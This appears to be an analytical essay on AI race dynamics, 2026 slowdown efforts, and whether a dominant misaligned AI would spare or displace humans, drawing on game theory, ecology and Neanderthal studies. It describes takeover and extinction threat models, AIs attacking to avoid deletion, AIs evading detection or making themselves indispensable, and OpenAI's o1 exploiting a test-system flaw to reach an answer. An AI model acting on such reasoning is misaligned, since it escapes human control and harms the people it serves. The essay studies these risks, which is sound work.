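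In a trust dilemma, inspections can miss some violations as long as they make each side confident enough that the other is holding back. Katzke and Futerman think this is possible because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, which satellites can detect without revealing many military secrets. They concede that inspection would be harder if developers could spread training over many sites or do it with much less computing power.

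They may still underestimate how much trust is needed. In one of their examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. By the same reasoning, it would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would not build one. Inspections would have to be very good to provide that much confidence.

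*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when the incentive to race disappears. Armstrong and colleagues counted a disaster as a loss for every team, but at an enmity of 1 it was no worse than a rival's victory. Roussel and colleagues allow a disaster to be far worse than a rival's victory. In their model, each of two states either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pauses to make its AI safe.

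In a simplified version, winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −C to each state. If two equal states pause, each has an even chance of eventually winning, so pausing is worth 0.5. If one state raced alone and was certain to win unless a catastrophe occurred, the 15% risk of catastrophe would make its expected payoff 0.85 − 0.15C. At C = 1 that is 0.7, so it would race. If C is above about 2.3, it does better to pause as long as the other state pauses too. If the other state raced, it would still race as well, because it would face the 15% risk either way.

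In the full model, where one state can be ahead of the other, racing is hardest to avoid when the two are nearly level. A state that is well ahead may pause while the other keeps racing to try to overtake it. If a catastrophe looks bad enough, both pause without having to trust each other. Pausing also becomes easier if the prize is less exclusive, for instance because the loser would share some of the benefits. *Against racing to AGI* adds that one state's decision to race makes the other more likely to race, so a state that races to protect itself may create the competitor it fears.

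The outcome in all these models depends on how dangerous the decision-makers think the race is. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes a way out if the racers realise that they are in "a suicide race rather than a winnable one". Roussel and colleagues think opinion is moving in that direction, citing polls and open letters from researchers. But public opinion is only indirect evidence of what the few people who make these decisions think, and in September Trump was still talking about winning.

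### Attempts to slow down in 2026

In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets for its own development. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over competitors. The new rule is much like the race model's equilibrium, where a leader can take more precautions the further ahead it is. If every company followed this rule, at most one could pause at any time, and in a close race none would.

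In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if companies used it for safety research. He wanted leading companies to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states, including China.

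Anthropic committed to giving the evaluators access without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised similar access, while Elon Musk of xAI replied "Dario is right". As Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out, neither response endorsed the whole plan. Letting evaluators in probably slows a company only a little, so other companies can match that promise fairly easily. Joint limits on progress would slow them much more, and Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

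The evaluators could still make later limits easier to agree on. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of rivals' capabilities tends to make a race more dangerous, but evaluators would mainly check whether a company was taking the precautions it claimed. A company that knew its rivals were being careful would have less reason to skip precautions itself. In the experiment, however, players could see everything their rivals did and still often chose Unsafe.

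Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* doubts that commercial rivals will restrain themselves. It cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Anthropic and OpenAI are competing for market dominance before they go public, so either could lose a lot of money by slowing down alone.

A government can reduce this problem by bringing the companies together. At the end of September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It shows that competitors can accept a common standard for oversight. It is much weaker evidence that they could slow down together, since a company that broke a voluntary agreement on speed could keep any lead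 it gained.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further in November and proposed legislation. Its principles include mandatory risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits to stop AI from improving itself entirely without people. Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and had taken first steps towards following the other principles voluntarily. A law with penalties would help American companies slow down together, because none would have to rely on the others' promises.

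However, it would not bind China, and Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He hopes Anthropic's example will draw competitors into what he calls a race to the top on safety, which works best if Anthropic leads. The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which encourages others to race, and that its safety standards are still woefully inadequate.

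The United States and China agreed in late September to hold a dialogue on superintelligence and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue was due to meet by November. China called it an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (The Express Tribune, 2026). *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published on 11 November by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoted the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that work on the dialogue had begun. He said the two countries were still establishing the warning channel, and he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

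A warning channel could stop an accident from turning into a war. If an American AI agent escaped and shut down a Chinese hospital, a prompt call might persuade China that it was not a deliberate attack. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the analyst Paul Triolo points out that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. But neither country would learn from the channel whether the other was cutting corners on safety. Sharing test methods might do more to encourage restraint, because it could help both governments reach a similar view of how dangerous the race is.

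Chris McGuire, a former American national security official quoted by VOA, thinks the two governments may already be close to the limit of what they can agree on. He thinks the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Roussel and colleagues find racing hardest to avoid in roughly this situation. Amodei wants to keep restricting chip exports to China while seeking its cooperation. A longer American lead might let American companies take more care, but it could also push China to cut corners to catch up, and make China more likely to suspect that an American offer of joint restraint was only a way to stay ahead.

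## Whether a dominant AI would leave humans alive

In the race models, an AI that nobody controls is worth nothing to any of the racers, but the models don't address whether people would survive it. Suppose such an AI has become dominant and its goals are not human goals. It might aim to find as many prime numbers as possible, or something stranger, with no particular aim of hurting anyone. Whether people live then depends on how much their survival would hinder or help the AI's goals.

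Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave their answer in the title of a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit organisation. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) gives reasons why a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill people without hating them:

- People could interfere with its plans.
- They could build a second superintelligence with different goals, which would be a far more dangerous opponent.
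- They depend on matter and energy that it could use for something else.

People might interfere with a dominant AI or build a rival AI, which gives it a reason to disarm them but not necessarily to kill them. It can already stop them from resisting, and it could prevent a rival by destroying the factories that make advanced chips and making sure nobody rebuilt them. MIRI replies that an AI with an easy way to remove its rivals for good would probably take it. An AI that left people alive would have to guard them forever, and even a very good guard can fail. If people had a one-in-a-million chance each year of secretly building a rival, the total risk would be 0.01% over a century but about 63% over a million years.

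An AI that planned a million years ahead might prefer to kill everyone. But it would have that long to improve its defences, and it is hard to see how people without advanced chips could threaten it by then. People are most dangerous to the AI while it is still fighting for control, which is also when they are hardest to kill.

The need for matter and energy doesn't weaken as the AI grows stronger. MIRI compares people to the crabgrass on a construction site, which builders destroy without a thought. It expects that waste products and heat from self-replicating machinery could make the Earth uninhabitable within months. The world now uses roughly 20 terawatts of power, and the Earth receives about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight. After thirteen doublings, industry would release about as much heat as the Sun delivers, and the planet would be far too hot for people. If industry doubled every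 month, this would take little more than a year. The AI could avoid this by putting its industry in space, if it had a reason to.

### What people could offer in trade

People might earn a living by working for the AI, even if it could do every job better, because of comparative advantage. This is the principle that each side gains by concentrating on the work for which it gives up least. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries. Freedonia is better at making both hot dogs and buns. It needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either. To have 30 of each, Freedonia must work for 26 hours and Sylvania for 50. If Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, it needs only 25 hours and Sylvania only 45.

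The example assumes that each country keeps its land and that its workers survive whether they trade or not. A dominant AI could instead take the land, food and energy that keep people alive. Suppose the resources that sustain one person would yield the AI 50 units a year, and the person can produce 3. While the person's property is secure, the AI can gain up to 3 units a year by trading. If it takes the property, it gains 50 a year and loses the 3. Even if taking it did 500 units' worth of damage, the AI would be better off within eleven years.

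Comparative advantage means that a person will be relatively good at something, but it doesn't guarantee that their work will pay for their upkeep. Horses' work no longer covered their upkeep once farmers had tractors. Yudkowsky also mentions the European colonisation of America, where Native American labour was not necessarily worth more to the colonists than Native American land.

The figures of 50 and 3 are invented, and the true ones would depend on which resources the AI lacked. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) points out that people need energy to live but don't need computer chips. An AI short of energy would do better to let them starve. One short of chips but with plenty of energy might hire them to maintain its servers, because doing the job itself would tie up chips it wanted for something more valuable. The resources that kept a person alive might then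 be worth only 1 unit to the AI, so it would gain by keeping alive a worker who produced 3. Greater intelligence would not end this trade, because a more capable AI loses more whenever it spends its chips on routine work.

A shortage of chips is unlikely to last, however, because a dominant AI could devote factories, materials and energy to making more. It could also design repair robots that needed very little computing power. People might therefore be useful for the years or decades it took the AI to build up its industry, but not afterwards.

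### Property and contract rights for AIs

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, are mainly interested in an earlier period, when AIs are strong enough to threaten people but could still lose a war. They treat humans as one player and AIs as another. Each can attack, which for humans includes shutting an AI down or changing its goals, or it can leave the other alone. Their illustrative payoffs are:

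| | Humans attack | Humans hold back |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs hold back** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

An attacker wins resources that the other side would have used, but fighting destroys some of them, and more if both sides attack. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and end up with 1,000 when they could have had 3,000.

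Salib and Goldstein think current law pushes people and AIs into this position. Companies own their AIs and have commercial reasons to replace any whose goals differ from their own. An AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth much less than a replacement with an 80% overlap. An AI that expects deletion also has nothing to lose, so legal punishment can't deter it.

One possible remedy is to give AIs a right not to be deleted. Suppose this right raises an AI's payoff from obeying people to 1,500 and leaves the people who exploit it with 3,500. The AI then does better by obeying than by fighting for 1,000, and people do better than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But the arrangement is fragile, and it would fail if attacking a passive opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, because people could not give the AI more than 1,000 and still keep more than 3,000 for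 themselves. The AI would also doubt people's promise not to delete it, because they would gain by breaking it.

Salib and Goldstein prefer the rights that companies already have, to own property, make contracts and sue for damage. A contract not to start a war would be useless, since no court would be left to enforce it. Courts could enforce small contracts, though, such as a supply of computing power in return for a vaccine. In the model, each such trade is worth 3 to both sides, and they can go on trading for as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 trades, each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by a surprise attack:

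| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs trade** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | more than 5,000 each |

The prisoner's dilemma has become a trust dilemma, like the one Katzke and Futerman saw between the United States and China. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side, each should trade only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. If it is worth 15,000, just over 9% is enough. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting the rights would itself show AIs that people meant to cooperate.

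Their calculation gives distant trades the same weight as immediate ones. They say that discounting later trades would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but this is true only if the discount is small. If each trade counts for 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series of them is worth 3,000, which is less than the 5,000 from attacking. An economy with billions of trades a year could easily keep the discount per trade below the required 0.06%. But fear of a future attack also acts as a discount, so an AI that thought the risk high enough might still attack.

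A bigger problem is that the winner of a war gets a fixed 5,000 in the model, while the gains from trade keep growing. In reality, a victorious AI would keep using the resources it had won. If those resources yielded 50 units a year per person, and trading with that person yielded 3, trade would never become the better choice. Peace through trade therefore depends on people producing more than their upkeep is worth to the AI, or on their being able to make it lose a great deal in a war.

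Trade seems to reduce violence between people. Salib and Goldstein note that Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. They also cite a randomised trial in which Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But neither side in these cases could replace the other with machines, so the cases are weak evidence of how an AI that could do so would treat humans.

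Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would do nothing to restrain an AI that could defeat people with almost no loss to itself and had nothing to gain from them. If the first candidates for rights are already that powerful, they write, "We are dead either way." An AI with a decisive strategic advantage might not be in that position. It could be sure of winning and still want to avoid a war that would destroy its suppliers and power stations. Salib and Goldstein also mention the possibility of an automatic system that would destroy resources the AI wanted if it took over.

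Rights could also help an AI reach that point, because it could spend its earnings on weapons or on improving itself. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AIs any right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their activities private. They would also let AIs keep their other rights only as long as they didn't use their wealth to become more dangerous. They argue that, at worst, rights would postpone a war that would otherwise start at once. This is reassuring only if the early war was nearly certain. If many of these AIs would have accepted shutdown, or if people would probably have won it, a delay that let the AIs grow stronger could be a disaster.

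### The low cost of sparing the Earth

An AI that gained nothing from people might still leave them alone because it would give up very little by doing so. The Earth receives less than half a billionth of the Sun's light. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for the Earth and still collect almost all of the Sun's light.

Yudkowsky replies that being able to spare a little sunlight isn't a reason to spare it. Half a billionth of the Sun's output is about the same share as $77 of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune, and Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who would like it. He would spend $77 on something he wanted, but his wanting it would explain the purchase far better than his wealth would. Similarly, an AI that wanted people to live wouldn't need a large solar system to keep them alive. Human bodies use about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts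 in total, which is about a two-hundred-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Growing food takes much more, but there would still be plenty.

Yudkowsky doubts that companies will build the easygoing AI some people hope for, which would stop after collecting a few gigawatts. He thinks commercial pressure favours AIs that keep trying when a problem is hard. He gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which was taking a computer security test when the program it was supposed to break into failed to start. It found a flaw in the test system, started the program itself and made it reveal the answer. If an AI escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would regard it as a failure and build another. A lazy AI might also build a hard-working one to serve it.

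This makes it likely that at least one AI would want a great deal of energy, but that AI might still give up half a billionth of it if it had some reason to. Yudkowsky is right that the size of the solar system can't protect people by itself, but it means that even a very weak reason to spare them might be enough.

Slight concern for people would be one such reason. If the AI valued their survival even a billionth as much as everything it could do with the Sun's light, it would do better to leave the gap. Yudkowsky suggests that training might give an AI a jumble of a hundred goals, at least one of which would always benefit from more energy. But the same jumble could contain some regard for people. He points out that even if Arnault spent his money at random, $77 at a time, it would probably run out long before he made any particular purchase. An AI's goals wouldn't be random in this way,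 though, because developers train AIs on human writing and reward them for helping people. That makes people a much more likely object of their goals than most things in the universe.

An AI's concern for people might still not benefit them. MIRI compares training with evolution, which shaped people to seek good nutrition but left many of them with a taste for junk food. Similarly, an AI that developers rewarded for pleasing people might end up wanting something that only resembled a pleased person, and it could make that using fewer resources if no people were involved.

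Sparing the Earth could also mean losing more than the sunlight that passes through a gap in the collectors. The AI would begin on Earth, so leaving the planet habitable might slow its early growth. The Sun should keep shining for about another five billion years, so a one-year delay would use up about one five-billionth of that time. A patient AI with no rivals could easily accept such a delay, but one that feared a competitor might not risk it.

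A dominant AI might also want the Sun. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains most of the matter within four light-years of the Earth, and that the energy in matter limits how much computing can be done with it. An AI that wanted this matter would take the Sun apart, and would have to provide artificial light to keep people alive. Lighting the Earth for five billion years would take less than a trillionth of the energy in the Sun's mass, if the AI could release that energy. This would use even less of the AI's resources, but the AI would have to do something for people instead of just leaving them alone.

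An AI with no concern for people could still have a selfish reason to spare them. It couldn't rule out that its apparent victory was a test, or that it would later meet a stronger civilisation that judged it by how it had treated the weak. If it saw a one-in-a-million chance of losing 1% of its resources as punishment, the expected loss would be about twenty times what it would give up by leaving the Earth its sunlight. But unknown judges could want anything, and one might punish the AI for wasting energy on people. The argument therefore works only if judges are more likely to favour mercy than to punish it. Perhaps they are, since any civilisation might worry about meeting a stronger one.

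Finally, an alien civilisation or a distant AI that cared about people could offer the dominant AI something in return for sparing them, and even a tiny amount could make up for the resources it gave up by doing so. The dominant AI would have to believe that this trading partner existed, and the partner would need a way to check that people were still alive. The partner might also be satisfied with records detailed enough to recreate people later, in which case the dominant AI could make the records and then kill everyone.

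### From disempowerment to extinction

If an AI is dominant, has goals of its own and won't give up control, people are already disempowered. For them to die out, the AI's actions would also have to kill every group of survivors, deliberately or as a side effect. People would have to be less useful to the AI than the resources needed to keep them alive, and any concern for them, fear or compensation from outside would have to be too weak to make it keep even a few.

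The last condition is demanding, because keeping a few people alive would take almost no resources. For the same reason, arguments that sparing humans would take few resources support the survival of the species much more strongly than the survival of the people alive today. An AI with a slight wish for humanity to continue might be satisfied with ten thousand people in a reserve. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules around 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. Horses survived largely because people were fond of them, but most were not replaced when they died. A similar decline in the human population would leave about a billion people.

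Many people could also die before the AI was in a position to choose whether to spare them. An AI that expected resistance might release a disease to win quickly, even if it would have been willing to spare everyone after an easy victory. It could then keep the survivors alive with a very small share of its resources. This would be one of the worst disasters in history, but humans would not be extinct.

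A dominant AI could cause human extinction without a massacre by preventing all births and waiting about a century for the last person to die. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish the loss of the ability to reproduce from extinction itself, since people would still be alive when they lost it. Those people might find a slow extinction easier to resist than a sudden attack, but a dominant AI would by definition be able to stop them.

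Survival under such an AI would also be insecure. The AI might need human workers while it built its industry and then need the land they lived on, or it might spare the Earth until it began dismantling the Sun. By then people would have nothing left to bargain with, so they would survive only as long as the AI had a reason to keep them.

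## Displacement without an attack

A dominant AI might kill people deliberately, but people could also be displaced without an attack, as working horses were when farmers bought tractors. Ecologists use the term competitive exclusion when one population disappears because another uses the same resources better. *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe* sets out the strict form of the principle, under which complete competitors cannot coexist over the long term. Competitors with somewhat different needs can sometimes coexist.

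### The competition equations

The standard model comes from Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, who developed it independently in the 1920s and 1930s. Two populations grow or shrink at the rates

N₁′ = r₁N₁ (1 − (N₁ + a₁₂N₂) / K₁)

N₂′ = r₂N₂ (1 − (N₂ + a₂₁N₁) / K₂)

where:

- N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the two populations;
- r₁ and r₂ are their growth rates when there is plenty of room;
- K₁ and K₂ are their carrying capacities, the numbers that the territory could support if each population had it to itself;
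- a₁₂ is how much one member of population 2 holds back population 1, compared with one extra member of population 1, and a₂₁ is the same thing in the other direction.

Suppose population 2 has filled the territory when a few members of population 1 arrive. N₁ is close to zero and N₂ is K₂, so population 1 grows at a rate of r₁(1 − a₁₂K₂/K₁) per head, which is positive if K₁ > a₁₂K₂. If instead population 1 has filled the territory and only a few members of population 2 remain, population 2 grows at a rate of r₂(1 − a₂₁K₁/K₂) per head, which is negative if K₂ < a₂₁K₁. If both conditions hold, population 1 can always establish itself and population 2 can never recover.

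The two populations also cannot settle at a balance in between. For neither to change, N₁ + a₁₂N₂ would have to equal K₁, and N₂ + a₂₁N₁ would have to equal K₂. Solving these gives

N₁ = (K₁ − a₁₂K₂) / (1 − a₁₂a₂₁)

N₂ = (K₂ − a₂₁K₁) / (1 − a₁₂a₂₁)

Under the two conditions, the numerator is positive for N₁ and negative for N₂, so one of the populations would have to be negative. If a₁₂a₂₁ is exactly 1, the equations have no solution. Population 2 dies out in both cases.

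A small advantage is enough. Suppose the two populations need exactly the same things, so that a₁₂ and a₂₁ are both 1. The territory could support 1,000 members of population 1 or 900 of population 2, and both can grow by up to 2% a year. If ten newcomers arrive, the equations give roughly these numbers:

| Years | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 900 |
| 1,000 | 70 | 840 |
| 2,000 | 360 | 570 |
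| 3,000 | 830 | 150 |
| 4,000 | 980 | 20 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 2 |

Population 2 never shrinks by more than about 0.2% a year. At that rate a band of 50 would lose one person every nine years or so, and its members might not notice anything wrong. The growth rates don't appear in either condition, so they affect how quickly population 2 disappears but not whether it does.

A modest difference in needs would save the resident population. If a₁₂ and a₂₁ were both 0.85, the populations would settle at about 850 newcomers and 180 residents. Being there first would decide which population survives only if each harmed the other more than itself, as when both values are 1.2. Ten newcomers would then die out, even though the territory could support more of them than of the residents.

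### The replacement of the Neanderthals

The closest known case of one toolmaking lineage outlasting another is modern humans' replacement of Neanderthals. Neanderthals had been the dominant humans in Europe for over 200,000 years. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* (Degioanni, Cabut et al., 2025) dates their disappearance to around 40,000 years ago, about when modern humans arrived. *Regional impacts of climate change and its relevance to human evolution*, a 2020 review, describes a gradual replacement in which some Neanderthals may have survived in southern Iberia until about 36,000 years ago. Modern humans had not yet settled that region. Claims of later survival are doubtful, because radiocarbon dating is close to its limit at this age and slight contamination makes a sample look too young.

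In *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008) tested whether climate change could explain the Neanderthals' disappearance. They used climate simulations and dated archaeological sites from three climatic phases between about 43,000 and 36,500 years ago to work out what conditions each population lived in. Then they calculated where Neanderthals could have lived in the milder last phase if their needs had stayed the same. The suitable area had grown, but the Neanderthals had retreated to the Mediterranean. Modern humans were spreading through central and southern Europe at the same time, so Banks and colleagues concluded that competition was responsible.

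The evidence for this is weak. The crucial projection rests on five Neanderthal sites, and none of the three versions of the test predicted their locations significantly better than chance. Ruling out climate also doesn't show that competition was the cause. Clive Finlayson, who studies the Neanderthals of Gibraltar, made this objection to a different study, which had ruled out a volcanic eruption. In Scientific American's *Did Modern Humans Not Environmental Catastrophe Extinguish the Neandertals?*, he complains that researchers blame modern humans by default and asks them to show that modern humans were responsible.

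The climate scientist Axel Timmermann simulated the competition between Neanderthals and modern humans as they moved across ice-age Europe and Asia. In *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction* (2020), he reports that the Neanderthals died out realistically only when he made modern humans much better at exploiting scarce food. Abrupt climate changes mattered in some regions, especially northern Europe, but did not cause the overall extinction. *Simulating Neanderthal extinction* (2020), his conference summary, adds low levels of interbreeding as a cause. The IBS Center for Climate Physics, where he works, quotes him as calling this the first major extinction that our species caused. His result is what the competition equations predict, but it depends on the rest of his model, and other models produce the same extinction without giving modern humans any advantage.

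*A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration* (Kolodny and Feldman, 2017) models a Europe with room for a fixed number of bands. At each step a random band dies out and a copy of another random band takes over its territory, regardless of species. Now and then a band arrives from Africa and may get the territory instead.

The descendants of any one band of modern humans that arrives in Europe will probably die out. With 100 territories, they have about a 1% chance of eventually holding all of them. But more bands keep coming, and once 500 have settled, the chance that at least one of them has succeeded is over 99%. Neanderthals who disappear from Europe cannot return, so modern humans will almost certainly replace them eventually, even if neither group has an advantage.

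The speed is also plausible. Kolodny and Feldman assumed that the two species overlapped for 12,000 years. For 5,000 people in bands of 50, they could reject the model only if territories changed hands less than about once in 500 years. They offer the model as a null hypothesis, a baseline for testing claims that modern humans were superior. Modern humans do have one advantage in the model, because migration runs mainly out of Africa, where their population was larger.

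Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, also removed competition from their model. They used software that conservationists use for endangered species, gave Neanderthals the birth and death rates of modern hunter-gatherers, and ran each simulation for 10,000 years. Inbreeding alone endangered only groups of about 50. Allee effects, the difficulties of living in a sparse population, such as finding a mate or enough helpers for a hunt, were more serious. In a population of 1,000, raising the average gap between births from three years to four caused extinction in all ten runs. Some hunter-gatherers today have longer gaps than that, though nobody knows whether Neanderthals did.

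Genetic evidence suggests that Neanderthal numbers had been small for hundreds of thousands of years, so it would be quite a coincidence if they had died out by chance just as modern humans arrived. Vaesen and colleagues reply that modern humans could have made things worse just by settling between Neanderthal groups. This would have cut the groups off from one another even if nobody competed for food.

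| Study | What ends the Neanderthals | Modern humans use resources better? | The two compete for territory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks and colleagues | Competition | Inferred from the result | Yes |
| Timmermann | Competition for scarce food, with some interbreeding | Yes | Yes |
| Kolodny and Feldman | Repeated migration and chance | No | Yes, on equal terms |
| Vaesen and colleagues | Small numbers and chance | No | No |

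These causes could have worked together, and the archaeological record is too sparse to separate them with confidence. Some attacks may have happened, but none of the causes requires modern humans to have attacked anyone, and two don't require modern humans to have been better at anything.

### What interbreeding does to the word "extinction"

Genetic studies had not detected any interbreeding when Banks and colleagues wrote, but the first draft of a Neanderthal genome provided evidence of it two years later. Living people with ancestry from outside Africa get roughly 1% to 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals, and ancient genomes date most of this mixing to between about 50,000 and 43,000 years ago. Kolodny and Feldman also cite DNA from an eastern Neanderthal whose ancestors had mixed with modern humans earlier, roughly 100,000 years ago.

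*A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, published in November 2025, treats interbreeding as the cause of the disappearance. In the model, modern humans repeatedly join Neanderthal communities and have children there, coming from a population so large that it never runs out of migrants. Neanderthals could disappear this way even if every one of them had descendants. If newcomers made up a tenth of a community each time, the Neanderthal share of its ancestry would fall to 35% after ten rounds of migration and about 1% after 44.

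The few genomes from late Neanderthals show no clear sign of recent modern human ancestry, which counts against absorption through interbreeding as the whole explanation for their disappearance. The share of Neanderthal ancestry in people today doesn't settle whether most Neanderthals were absorbed or died out. If 5,000 Neanderthals had merged completely into a population of 250,000 modern humans, they would have contributed about 2% of the combined ancestry. A few mixed families could have left a similar share if their descendants did well and all the other Neanderthals died out.

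The Neanderthals therefore went extinct as a separate population with its own way of life, but some of their genes survive. Modern humans absorbed some Neanderthals and outlasted the rest, though nobody knows the proportions.

### Selection among AIs

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies evolutionary reasoning to AI. Natural selection does not need genes. It needs only three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin identified:

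- **Variation:** individuals differ. Companies give their AIs different tasks, goals and rules.
- **Retention:** later versions resemble earlier ones. Developers reuse designs, data and training methods even when they train a new model from scratch.
- **Differential fitness:** some variants spread faster than others. Customers adopt the AIs that work best, and competitors imitate them.

AI clearly meets all three conditions. Web browsers, which Hendrycks uses as an example, also meet them, so the danger depends on which traits spread. Internet Explorer died out despite Microsoft's monopoly, and Microsoft built its replacement on the same technology as Google's Chrome.

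Hendrycks expects selfish traits to spread. He calls behaviour selfish if it helps an AI propagate at others' expense, whether or not the AI intends this. Suppose some companies tell their AIs never to break the law, while others tell theirs not to get caught. The second kind has more options and will sometimes make more money. If it starts with 1% of the market and its share grows by 5% per generation relative to the first kind's, it will have half the market after 94 generations and 99% after 188. Reaching 99% would take nearly two centuries with a new version every year, but about eight days if the AIs produced a new version of themselves every hour.

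Other selfish traits could look harmless. A company can't easily turn off an AI that runs its daily operations, so AIs that make themselves indispensable will tend to last longer. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, gives another example, AIs that help people build more intelligent successors that happen to be harder to understand.

Evolution also produces cooperation, but Hendrycks doubts that this would help people. Animals return favours when they can expect more in future, and a much more capable AI would soon have little to gain from human favours. Animals also help their relatives. By the biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule, such help spreads if the benefit to the relative, multiplied by how closely the two are related, exceeds what the helper loses. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so a gene that leaves its carrier with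 one fewer child can spread if it gives a sibling more than two extra children. An AI would have a relatedness of 1 to its exact copies and almost none to people. Even if AIs inherit human culture, as Moravec might have answered, they could preserve everything that people had written without keeping any people alive.

Developers choose which AIs to build, which looks more like breeding than natural selection. People bred wolves into dogs by keeping the ones they liked, and this did not make the animals more dangerous. Hendrycks gives several reasons to expect developers to have less control over AI than breeders had over dogs. A developer that holds back may lose to one that doesn't. Developers can reward only what they can see, so training may favour AIs that seem useful or say what people already believe. And if AIs come to design their successors, people will no longer be choosing which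 AIs to build.

His evidence is the move from rule-based programs to deep learning, in which a system learns from data or experience. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. In two hours, AlphaZero taught itself chess well enough to beat typical human players, but its reasoning is much harder to follow. This shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, but not that the resulting AIs are more selfish. Customers have good reasons to prefer an AI that does what they ask.

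Breeding works only while the breeder decides which animals reproduce. Hendrycks's argument therefore seems fairly weak for AIs that spread only when a company decides to train and deploy them, and much stronger for AIs that could copy themselves or choose their successors. He accepts that worldwide coordination could stop the competition that drives this selection, as a singleton might.

### How societies could stop needing people

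People could lose their influence even if every AI did what its owner asked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that economies, cultures and states have always needed people. People influence them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but also by being needed. If AIs did the work better and more cheaply, people would lose the influence that comes from being needed, and would find it harder to use their votes and money effectively.

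People earn money by being useful and spend it on things they want. American workers receive about 60% of the country's output as pay, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of output. Companies that kept people in charge of every decision might lose to companies that didn't. Workers would also stop learning skills that AIs seemed likely to take over, which would make the AIs even more competitive. Wages might give little warning. In a simplified projection that Kulveit and colleagues include, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

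Culture has needed people to spread it. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. AIs that wrote and recommended material for one another could sustain such an ideology without any human followers. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early example in Sydney, an unstable personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts ended up in training data, and other companies' models can now adopt the same personality with a little prompting.

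States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments that live on oil revenue tend to be less responsive to their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them. A government that lived on the profits of AI could be in the same position. If AIs also replaced its police and soldiers, there would be no human officers or troops who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

These systems can restrain one another, but repairing one may weaken another. For example, if a government taxed AI companies and paid everybody an income, people could go on buying what they wanted, but they would rely on a government that no longer needed them.

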